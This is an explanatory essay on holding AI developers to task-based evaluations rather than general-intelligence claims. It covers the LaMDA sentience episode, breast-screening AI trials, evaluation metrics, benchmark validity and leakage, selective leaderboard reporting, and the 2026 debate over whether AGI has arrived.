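# Task Evaluations, Published Limitations and AI Hype: Holding Developers to What Their Models Can Do

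## The 2022 argument against claims of general intelligence

On 17 June 2022 the Washington Post published *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, an opinion article by the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell about how technology companies describe artificial intelligence. They wrote it after a Google engineer came to believe that a chatbot could feel. Gebru and Mitchell objected to claims that machines reason, comprehend or amount to a superior intelligence. They argued that scientists should build models for particular tasks and let others judge the models on those tasks, and that the press should hold the companies to account.

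Four terms recur in the dispute. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words or characters are likely to come next. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses roughly this definition. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed meaning. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022) gives two senses: a single system that does many economically useful tasks at least as well as a person, and a machine with traits such as common sense, creativity and flexible learning. Accountability means that a developer must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

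### Lemoine and LaMDA

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was Google's system for building chatbots. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to it in the autumn of 2021 as part of ordinary testing for discriminatory or hateful speech. He later told Futurism that he had many conversations with the model, noted whatever looked wrong and gave the notes to the team that could retrain it. During an exchange about religion, the model produced text about its own rights and personhood, and Lemoine questioned it further.

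By April, Blake Lemoine had sent Google executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?", according to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022). It included a transcript in which the model likened being turned off to death. Two senior people at Google, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, looked into his claim that LaMDA was sentient and dismissed it. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality and, as Fortune (2022) reported, fired him after he went public.

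Lemoine told Tiku that he had concluded in his capacity as a priest that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it. When Tiku asked the model whether it ever thought of itself as a person, the answer was no. Lemoine explained that Tiku had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot Tiku seemed to want. On that reading, either answer fits the claim that LaMDA is a person, and it is hard to see what transcript could count against it.

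### Who the critics were

Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's Ethical AI team together. Gebru trained in computer vision at Stanford and had tested commercial face-analysis software with Joy Buolamwini. In 2020, Gebru and Mitchell wrote *Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper covers the risks of ever larger language models, including the risk that people read meaning and intention into fluent text.

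That autumn a Google executive told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several team members. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) reports that Gebru offered to remove her name if Google set up a more open review process and disclosed who had reviewed the paper. Otherwise, she would leave once her team was stable. Google refused and ended her employment at once. Gebru says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned. Google's head of research called the paper subpar and said its authors had not followed the approval process. According to Simonite's sources, Mitchell then ran a script over her work email to collect notes on incidents she thought discriminatory. Google fired her in February 2021, citing the removal of confidential documents. *Stochastic Parrots* appeared the next month with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors.

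So the two had a dispute with the company they were writing about, but none of the following five premises depends on their account of it.

### Five premises

The article is short, and Gebru and Mitchell did not number its steps. Spelled out, with one step filled in from their other work, the argument runs:

1. Developers make general claims about their systems (that they reason, comprehend, may even be slightly conscious) and describe poorly what the systems do.
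2. Nobody can check such a claim as stated, whereas people can check how well a system does a particular task.
3. When developers publish results and limitations, outsiders can hold them responsible.
4. Journalists repeat the general claims when they should be testing them.
5. The hype distracts the public and regulators from present harms, and it moves blame for those harms from the company to the product.

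General claims about AI were easy to find in 2022. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, tweeted in February that large language models "may be slightly conscious". Two days before Tiku's story, Agüera y Arcas, who had dismissed Lemoine's claim, published an article in the Economist in which, by Gebru and Mitchell's account, he described LaMDA as an "artificial cerebral cortex". According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, companies such as OpenAI took up the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. But Google's record was more mixed than the premise suggests. Its researchers had warned in January 2022 that people might share personal thoughts with chat agents that impersonate humans, and its spokesman told Tiku that it made no sense to anthropomorphise current models.

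Whether such talk misled Lemoine is a separate question, and AI researchers disagreed about it that same weekend. Miles Brundage of OpenAI doubted that his company's statements had contributed to the confusion, as Kahn reported, and Bender replied sarcastically. The case seems weak evidence against the companies, because Lemoine had direct access to the model and his employer had told him he was wrong. People also imagine a mind behind fluent text without any marketing. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, retells the story of ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that followed a few simple rules, mostly turning the user's statements into questions. Its inventor's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her conversation with it. Companies can strengthen the illusion, and a chat window in which the software writes "I" probably does.

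The argument depends more on its claim about checking, and Tiku's story includes a small example. Lemoine said that LaMDA had good ideas about how to prove P = NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, and how to unify quantum theory with general relativity. When Tiku asked it for bold ideas about climate change, it suggested public transport, less meat, food in bulk and reusable bags. One question with no scoring rule is a weak test, but readers can judge the answer, which nobody could do with the claim that LaMDA was "sentient". Mitchell has held opponents of the AI companies to the same standard. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT4", she objected that nobody knew what counted as more powerful, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

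Still, some general claims are easier to test than others. If AGI means the ability to do economically useful work, somebody can choose a list of jobs and people can test a system on each one. A developer willing to restate the claim as such a list can avoid the objection. Defining AGI as creativity and common sense makes this impossible without a theory of what those are. Task results also need interpretation. Bender points out that claims about capabilities are extrapolations from specific, finite benchmarks, and this extrapolation can lead from a modest score to a grand conclusion.

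Gebru's study with Buolamwini, *Gender Shades*, found gender and racial bias in commercial facial recognition. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, credits it with pushing the companies concerned to make their systems safer. Because outsiders ran the study, it supports independent testing, but it is at best indirect evidence that a company's own published list of failures would have had the same effect.

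Gebru and Mitchell faulted journalists too, quoting coverage of "foundation models" whose properties "border on the uncanny". Tiku's story is a poor example of such coverage because it reported Lemoine's belief alongside Google's denial, Bender's and Mitchell's objections and Tiku's own trial of the model. Urging reporters to hold power to account also does not solve a problem Thais raises, that they may lack the technical background to characterise a system correctly even when its developers describe it precisely.

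The last premise joins two claims, one of which could be true without the other. One is that excitement over machine minds draws attention away from the harms language models cause. Gebru and Mitchell feared this would happen to findings such as those of a study in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continued the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" with something violent in 66 of 100 attempts. Perhaps it does, but the sentience story was also the Post's reason for printing an article about bias in language models. After Google fired him, Lemoine also told interviewers that he cared less about convincing anyone of LaMDA's sentience than about its prejudice against some races and religions.

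Gebru and Mitchell also argued that if a product is sentient, its wrongdoing looks like the work of an independent being, and people overlook the company that made the decisions. Something close to this happened in Albania in September 2025, when the prime minister announced that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders. Bender discusses that case alongside an older analysis by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who listed four things that blur responsibility for software: many people have a hand in it, licences deny liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people blame the computer because it is the nearest cause. Only the last has much to do with believing that software has a mind. People can also blame a nearby human, such as the safety driver in a self-driving test, without any influence from hype. Toning down the hype would therefore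 remove one way of avoiding responsibility but leave several others.

### Building for tasks and evaluating on tasks

In the article, Gebru and Mitchell addressed what scientists should build as well as how they should test it. They wanted scientists to focus on "building models that meet people's needs for different tasks" and to evaluate those models on that basis.

Suppose a company sells one general chatbot and publishes careful error rates for translating letters, summarising medical notes and reviewing contracts. The company has evaluated the chatbot on these tasks but did not build it for any of them, and will also sell it to people who want investment advice or a companion. To meet the demand as written, the company would have had to build a model specifically for a task such as translation or summarising.

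Gebru later defended this demand at length with the philosopher Émile Torres. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises their view that a system meant to do anything is unsafe, because "one cannot design appropriate tests" for what people should and should not use it for, and that engineers should build well-scoped systems. Mitchell has called "general purpose" a myth. Building only well-scoped systems would mean losing the usefulness of general models. In 2022 Kahn was already describing how they translated, summarised and answered questions, often without much training for each job. Someone who values that usefulness can reject the demand to build only well-scoped systems and still accept the demand about evaluation.

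The article's call for disclosure is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Gebru and Mitchell found documentation of the training data missing, along with guardrails, regulation and an understanding of how the models work. Their request that companies publish where a model fails and how often comes instead from their other work, chiefly Mitchell's on model cards and Gebru's on datasheets for datasets, two formats for documenting a model and its data. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and colleagues wrote that understanding the limitations of language models, and putting their success in context, helps to reduce hype. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after working at Google, published the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* in 2023. It asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

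Gebru and Mitchell wrote that nobody had shown AGI to be feasible, "never mind a net good". They were describing the evidence in 2022, not predicting that AGI would never arrive.

### What counts as hype

Capability hype means claims about what AI can do that go beyond the evidence available at the time, whether or not they later come true. Thais cites Elon Musk, who in 2015 called self-driving "almost" a solved problem. That remark was hype in 2015, even though driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. A team may also test a diagnostic tool properly at one hospital and report the result accurately, only for the tool to fail at a second hospital with different patients. The team's report would still be sound, but a salesman who cited it to the second hospital as proof that the tool would work there would be hyping it.

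Under Thais's stricter definition, a performance claim is hype unless it follows from mathematical or statistical theory, or unless it rests on reproducible research, holds up outside the original experiment and is worded precisely. Reporting a high score on a multiple-choice benchmark as "language understanding" fails the requirement for precise wording. Nobody may know at the time whether a result will hold up elsewhere, so an honest claim can become hype in retrospect. Judging a claim by the evidence available when it was made avoids this problem.

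Gebru and Mitchell blamed company leaders and the profit motive, while Thais focuses on how researchers work. Researchers test systems in controlled conditions but release them into messier ones. They leave out uncertainty and describe a benchmark as broader than it is, and funders reward them for sounding novel. Some cheat, as when the Chinese company Baidu broke the rules of ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, to get better numbers for its marketing. Thais's objection to DeepMind's researchers calling a Go-playing program "superhuman" is unconvincing, because the claim is about a named task and games against the best human players can settle it.

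The same standard applies to people who play capabilities down. Thais judged in 2024 that the flaws of large language models left them "perhaps of limited practical utility", which now looks wrong. The strongest models of late 2026 write and repair software, complete long tasks with little supervision and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open, none of which LaMDA could do. Some general claims that were hype in 2022 would now be supported by evidence, so each premise needs testing again on current systems.

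The critics' theory should also be testable. Bender and colleagues held that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, complains of many misreadings of that paper, including the word "just" in "just a stochastic parrot", and stresses that she and her co-authors wrote it in 2020 about the models of that time. But unless somebody lists in advance which tasks can be done by manipulating form, a defender can add each new success to the list afterwards, which makes the theory as hard to check as the companies' claims.

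## What it means to evaluate a model on a task

A task evaluation, the kind of test Gebru and Mitchell asked for, measures how well a system does a specified job for specified users under stated conditions, using a metric suited to that job. It also identifies the people affected and includes a comparison, a threshold for acceptable use and a measure of uncertainty. Breast cancer screening is a good example because two large studies of it from 2026 include nearly all of these parts.

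### The parts of a real evaluation

In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two people normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Google system could replace the second reader. This task is narrower than "detecting breast cancer" because the software decides whether to call a woman back for further tests, and a person still reads every image. Google researchers ran the study with NHS hospitals and universities, so it is partly a company's test of its own product.

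The software most affects the women being screened, who never use it. The main part of the study used mammograms from 115,973 women aged 50 to 70 at five screening services. In *Oversight of AI*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) recommended a chart for identifying both users and other people a system affects. Developers list the intended and unintended members of each group. They then ask what happens to them where the system works as planned, where someone uses it for something else, and where it will not work. Developers filling in the chart for software that reads mammograms would soon identify women under 50, whom this study left out.

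Conditions of use include the scanners, the staff and the year. The system flagged 10.9% of women for recall when their images came from a newer scanner, against 6.3% for an older model from the same manufacturer. Kelly and colleagues also ran it live at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it influence care, using a cut-off they had set on images from 2016. At the two services involved, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The software still separated cancers from healthy breasts about as well as before, but the team had to reset the cut-off because it no longer suited the new images. A hospital that planned its clinics from the first part of the study alone would have had far too few appointments.

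The metric should count what people care about, and small choices about what to count can greatly change the result. The system found 54.1% of cancers when the team counted every cancer that came to light within 39 months, but 91.3% when the team counted only those that screening had caught at the time. Both figures are correct, but the higher one leaves out the cancers that human readers missed, so it cannot show whether the software would catch any of them.

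The system's 54.1% is better than it sounds without a comparison, because the first human reader scored 43.7% on the same measure. The system correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women, 94.3% against the reader's 95.2%. Hospitals also need to compare whole workflows. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with software cut total reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 18 to 20%, but the panels that settle disagreements had 60% more reading to do.

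Evaluators also have to decide how good is good enough, preferably before seeing the results. Kelly and colleagues allowed the system to be at most 5% worse than the first reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them, and allowed the rate with AI to be up to 20% higher. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% interval on that ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI support does not make interval cancers much more common, but it does not establish that AI support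 makes them rarer.

Uncertainty is the easiest thing to lose in a short summary. Among 2,192 women in one decile of a deprivation index, Kelly and colleagues found that the system's detection rate was seven points higher than the human reader's, but the system still failed the 5% test for that group. So few of these women had cancer that the interval for the difference ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better.

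### Accuracy, recall and precision

Suppose that a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer, and can buy one of two models. Model A finds 20 of the cancers and raises 50 false alarms. Model B finds 90 and raises 400. Three common metrics are:

- accuracy = (cancers found + healthy people cleared) ÷ everyone screened
- recall = cancers found ÷ all cancers
- precision = cancers found ÷ everyone flagged

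| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 20 | 90 |
| Cancers missed | 80 | 10 |
| False alarms | 50 | 400 |
| Healthy people cleared | 9,850 | 9,500 |
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Recall | 20% | 90% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 18.4% |

A clinic that chose by accuracy would buy model A and miss 80 cancers out of 100. A program that cleared everybody without looking at any images would score even higher, at 99.0%. Because 99% of the people are healthy, accuracy here mostly measures how well a model classifies healthy people. It also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. For this reason, Mitchell asked the senators not to write "accuracy" into law and to require whichever metrics suit the task.

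Recall alone is not enough to choose between the models, since a program that flagged everybody would have a recall of 100%. Model A has higher precision, but the choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Moving from A to B finds 70 more cancers and causes 350 more false alarms, or five for each extra cancer. B is the better model if missing a cancer is more than five times as bad as calling back a healthy person. Most patients would probably say it is, although the answer could be different for slow cancers that would never have caused any trouble.

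B's recall of 90% is also an average. Suppose 60 of the 100 people with cancer belong to one group and 40 to another, and B finds 58 of the 60 and 32 of the 40. Recall is then 97% in the first group and 80% in the second. Reporting results separately for each group of people or each condition of use is called disaggregated evaluation.

The 80% figure is based on only 40 cancers, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 65% to 90%. (Intervals computed this way should contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies.) The interval for the first group is about 89% to 99%. Although the two intervals overlap slightly, the interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 4 to 32 points. B therefore probably does serve the second group worse, but how much worse is still uncertain. Estimating the 80% figure to within five points either way would take about 250 cancers. If 1% of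 the second group has cancer, the clinic would have to screen about 25,000 people from that group.

### Averages that hide failures

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, cite a case from *Gender Shades*, Gebru's study with Buolamwini. A program that classified faces as male or female was 90% accurate overall, but it got 34.5% of darker-skinned women wrong and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Burnell and colleagues point out that anyone could raise the overall figure without changing the program by testing it only on light-skinned faces. The 90% therefore depends on the test photographs as much as on the program.

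Burnell and colleagues propose that developers break results down by every feature likely to affect performance, and explain how they arrived at any average. Test designers should vary those features deliberately and label each item with them. Developers should then publish the result on every item, along with information about the item, so that others can work out breakdowns the developer never thought of or preferred not to make. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo, in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full.

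Results on single items can also reveal problems unrelated to groups of people. One breast-screening system did better overall than six radiologists, yet it missed several cancers that all six had found, and the researchers could not easily explain why. A hospital might reasonably decide to use the software alongside a radiologist. In another case, an image classifier that seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses had learned to use backgrounds and watermarks naming a picture's source, which would not help it recognise a real horse.

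This labelling takes work, and dividing the data into many small groups can produce misleading results. If a developer makes 20 comparisons where no real difference exists, about one will look significant by chance at the usual 95% level. Burnell and colleagues recommend large and varied test sets, statistical corrections for multiple comparisons and, where possible, choosing the features in advance.

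### Construct validity

A test can have a sensible metric and narrow confidence intervals and still measure something other than its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Validity is easier to check in cancer screening, because doctors eventually learn who had cancer, but no similar follow-up exists for "language understanding".

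*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper by Raji, Bender and colleagues, compares the field's best-known benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book. Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. It has a room for carrots, a room for things you find on a wall and a hall of very light things, in no particular order. At the end, Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues think that adding tasks would not make a benchmark "general", just as adding rooms would not make the museum complete. Any set of test items is finite, comes from a particular source, and reflects the choices of the people who made it.

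The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) benchmark began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of its makers' colleagues. The makers filtered these mainly on practical grounds, such as licences and file formats, and kept eight or nine tasks, all of which involved classifying English sentences or pairs of sentences. ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, took its categories from a database of English words that people in another field had built for another purpose. In 2011, about 45% of its images came from the United States and about 1% from China. A model with a high score on either benchmark can do those tasks on that kind of data. Microsoft nonetheless called a high score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

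Being finite cannot be the whole problem with a benchmark, because the mammogram studies were finite too, and pollsters learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand. But a pollster knows which population the thousand should represent and can draw from it at random, and a screening service has its list of women to invite. Nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so nobody can tell whether eight tasks are a fair sample of it. Read this way, the museum comparison is convincing against benchmarks that claim to measure a general ability, but it does not apply to benchmarks for a well-defined piece of work. Raji and colleagues want more benchmarks of the second kind. For broader abilities, they suggest other methods, including error analysis and tests designed to make a system fail.

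They also quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff on averaging across tasks. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for classifying irises, but a person about to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more, and the mean of the two scores is no use to anybody. Martin (2022), in *AI off the Rails*, a response to a talk by Bender, would call any result meaningless unless it helps to answer a question that someone outside machine learning cares about. Iris classification may not meet that standard, since botanists do not seem to have wanted a classifier. The standard is a sound rule for a customer but too strict for research, where a toy problem can be a good way to compare methods.

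More recent benchmarks have many of the same weaknesses. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. The exact percentages are uncertain because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately, but the 16% figure would still be too low after allowing for any plausible amount of disagreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

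One example Bean and colleagues give is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but object to using a score on it to make claims about "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the benchmark does not measure these skills separately.

### Leaks, poor samples and flattering choices

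A critic of Gebru and Mitchell could reply that a task test misleads as easily as a general claim does, and looks more scientific. Software engineering provides plenty of evidence for this. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, writes a fix, and passes if the fix passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI produced this version in 2024, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI later stopped reporting scores on it and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

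One reason was leakage. The projects and their fixes are public, so models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or fixes. Google's model could do so given only a problem's ID number. Leakage raises scores, but the benchmark also had faults that lowered them. Engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full set is seriously flawed. Some of the hidden tests, for instance, required a particular function name that the description never mentioned.

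According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy items leak more often than hard ones, so the hard items provide most of the remaining information. But many of the hard items in SWE-bench Verified were broken. OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and the best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the new tasks were broken too, and withdrew its advice. If that estimate is right, a pass rate of 80% must include some broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

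A project's maintainers may reject a fix even if it passes sound tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. METR also included human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the reviewers would reject about half of the AI fixes that had passed the automatic tests. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback, so the result does not show what the models of late 2026 can do, but it does show how far a score can drop when maintainers judge the work.

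Samples can be unrepresentative in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good result is therefore weak evidence about problems with awkward numbers. Developers have also run different parts of the same test. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems and that Anthropic tested an earlier Claude model on 489. Epoch AI itself left out 16 that would not run reliably, and expects this to have made almost no difference. In principle, though, a model that scored 75% on 477 problems could have scored anything from 72% to 76% on all 500, a range wider than some of the leads developers have advertised.

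Some evidence also supports the suspicion that developers choose flattering tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors above the true value, because the scores are noisy. Singh and several co-authors disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking. But Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has also said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

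It is unclear how common this is. According to *GardenBench* (2026), outside researchers have measured lower scores on some benchmarks than the developers reported. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of models' ability from nine benchmarks whose results leading developers publish with estimates from ten whose results they do not. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers tune their models to the published benchmarks or report scores strategically, though with only 19 benchmarks it could have missed a modest effect.

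Missing scores are just as hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no results for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which the best models get close to full marks. That is a good reason to drop a test, but a developer might also leave one out because it costs too much to run or because the score was embarrassing. Readers can't tell which reason applies from the missing score alone.

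The critic's reply therefore applies to many published scores, but much less to testing on tasks itself. Engineers found the broken problems in SWE-bench because they could inspect them one by one.

Burnell and colleagues want developers to publish information about every test item, but published items end up in training data. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items back. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proposes that companies build tests from their own private data and run them repeatedly to learn how much the scores vary before anyone publishes them. Keeping items private reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't remove it, and outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the items.

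A trial on new patients avoids leaks because nobody knows the answers when it begins, but it is slow. Gommers and colleagues enrolled their first participant in April 2021 and published the interval cancer results in January 2026. Few developers of language models keep a product on sale for that long.

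## Whether task results are enough when models are general

The mammogram software does one task, so its evaluators could specify who would use it, on which scanners, and how well it had to perform. Gebru and Mitchell's argument is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which people use for any task they think of.

### The case against calling a model general

Mitchell told the senators that "general purpose" is a myth. Developers of older systems collected training data for a particular job, whereas developers of language models collect as much text as they can, and that text happens to contain examples of many tasks, such as translated pages and answered questions. In Mitchell's view, people who call the resulting system "general" are simply not specifying those tasks. Calling a system general does not ensure that it will work for anything else.

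Mitchell's example is a Google blog post about PaLM, one of the company's language models. Google wrote that PaLM had never been trained on matching sentences in Bengali and English, which made its translations between the two languages seem remarkable. Mitchell doubted that Google understood the training data well enough to know this. If the data did contain such pairs, PaLM had learned to translate from examples, as earlier translation programs did.

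In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) criticized claims based on patterns inside a model. A paper that went viral in 2023 had claimed that language models learned literal maps of the world. Its evidence was that a simple linear formula could predict a place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the place's name). Altmeyer and colleagues did much the same with a small neural network that they had never trained. They fed it data on places, including noisy versions of the coordinates and many random numbers. A linear formula fitted to the activations for some of the places then predicted roughly where the others were. They also found meaningful patterns with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that nobody considers intelligent.

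The experiment shows that a formula can recover coordinates from an untrained network because they were put into it. A language model has likewise read a great deal about where places are, so finding a map inside one is weak evidence of understanding. The experiment has no bearing on claims based on what a model can do, which are now the main evidence for AGI. Altmeyer and colleagues respond to those claims mostly by comparing models to a Swiss army knife, which is an effective general-purpose tool, yet nobody wonders whether it is intelligent. The comparison is limited because a general model's developer can't list everything it can do, as a knife's maker can list its blades.

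In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, including Mitchell, object to AGI as a goal and describe six traps. The most relevant here is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and the decisions take more work later. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, such as handling many tasks, handling tasks the model has not seen before, and accepting many kinds of input. A model could be general in one of these ways and not in another. Financial interests can also influence how AGI is defined. According to press reports that the paper cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit can be measured, but it does not show how general a system is.

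Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the objection that AGI only needs a better definition, and admit they cannot rule out that one is possible. They answer that people now attach so many hopes to the words "intelligence" and "generality" that even a careful definition would add to the hype. They may be right about the words, but that is no reason to think broad ability cannot be measured.

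In an interview in *Frugal AI*, Gebru (2026) repeats an argument made with Torres that a system meant to do anything is unsafe because nobody can test it properly. Gebru points out that nobody designs a single vehicle to carry one person, a hundred people or a helicopter, by land and by sea. In speech recognition, developers know what goes in, what should come out and how the two should be related, whereas ChatGPT accepts any input and can produce any output. Gebru also mentions Whisper, an OpenAI model that doctors use to transcribe notes on patients. It has invented whole passages, and in one case it turned a remark about a necklace into an account of a man with a knife killing people.

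Whisper turns speech into text and does little else apart from translation, so it is a poor example of a model without a task. Its transcripts can still contain sentences that nobody said. A hospital could check for this by comparing a sample of transcripts with the recordings and counting the invented sentences, without having to decide whether Whisper is too general.

Gebru's translation example is stronger. Meta announced a single model for 200 languages, 55 of them African. Small companies working on languages such as those of Ethiopia and Ghana told Gebru that potential investors then advised them to close, saying Facebook had solved the problem. On this account, the investors took a claim about 200 languages as proof of quality in each one.

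### What a list of tasks leaves out

People now use language models for thousands of jobs that no developer listed in advance. One person asks a model to turn family recipes into a shopping list for forty guests, and another asks it to check a lease against local law. A company that published careful results for 500 tasks would still have tested very few of the uses its customers find. When Mitchell objects that "general" leaves the tasks unspecified, the company can truthfully reply that it doesn't know what the tasks will be.

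Employers do not test a graduate on every duty of a job, because ability in one kind of work usually carries over to similar work. If models' abilities carry over as well, a developer who published only task results would be withholding something true and useful. Those results could even lead a regulator to underestimate a model's danger by making the model seem limited to the tasks tested.

This defence also makes claims that a model is general easier to check. It treats "general" as a prediction that the model's results on some tasks are a good guide to its results on untested tasks, which anyone can check by choosing new tasks and testing the model on them.

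*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature by Chen, Belkin and colleagues in February 2026, answered yes. By reasonable standards, they wrote, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises their three levels of evidence: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two levels and that general intelligence does not require the third. They pointed out that we judge people in this way too, without a single decisive test.

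Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in Nature and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard, citing a well-known 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Benchmarks cover narrow skills, and developers train for them. The same behaviour can also come from very different processes. Researchers once trained pigeons to sort photographs by whether they showed people. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a study of news sources, language models often reached the same verdicts on reliability as human judges. When there was little evidence, however, the human judges often withheld judgement, while the models still classified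 the source confidently.

Some of this reply is now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long tasks, and they played down proofs of isolated open problems as recombinations of known techniques. The strongest models now handle both long tasks and open problems, and their proofs are also some evidence for Chen and colleagues' third level.

The pigeons are still a good objection, because the birds had a real skill that was a poor guide to their other skills. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* makes the same point about language models. A person who can do one kind of task can usually do similar ones, but a model may do one very well and fail at another. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems, such as that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Those models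 are now old, and a 2026 model would probably ignore such details. Comparing models with people on exams still needs an argument, though. A bar exam is a reasonable guide to how a person will do as a lawyer partly because the person, unlike a model, has not memorised large parts of the internet.

Chen and colleagues count success on hard and varied tests as general intelligence, while their critics also want reliability under new conditions. The two groups could therefore accept every test result and still disagree about AGI. The critics' standard is more useful for someone deciding whether to use a model, and two sets of results from 2026 are relevant to it.

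### Learning unfamiliar games

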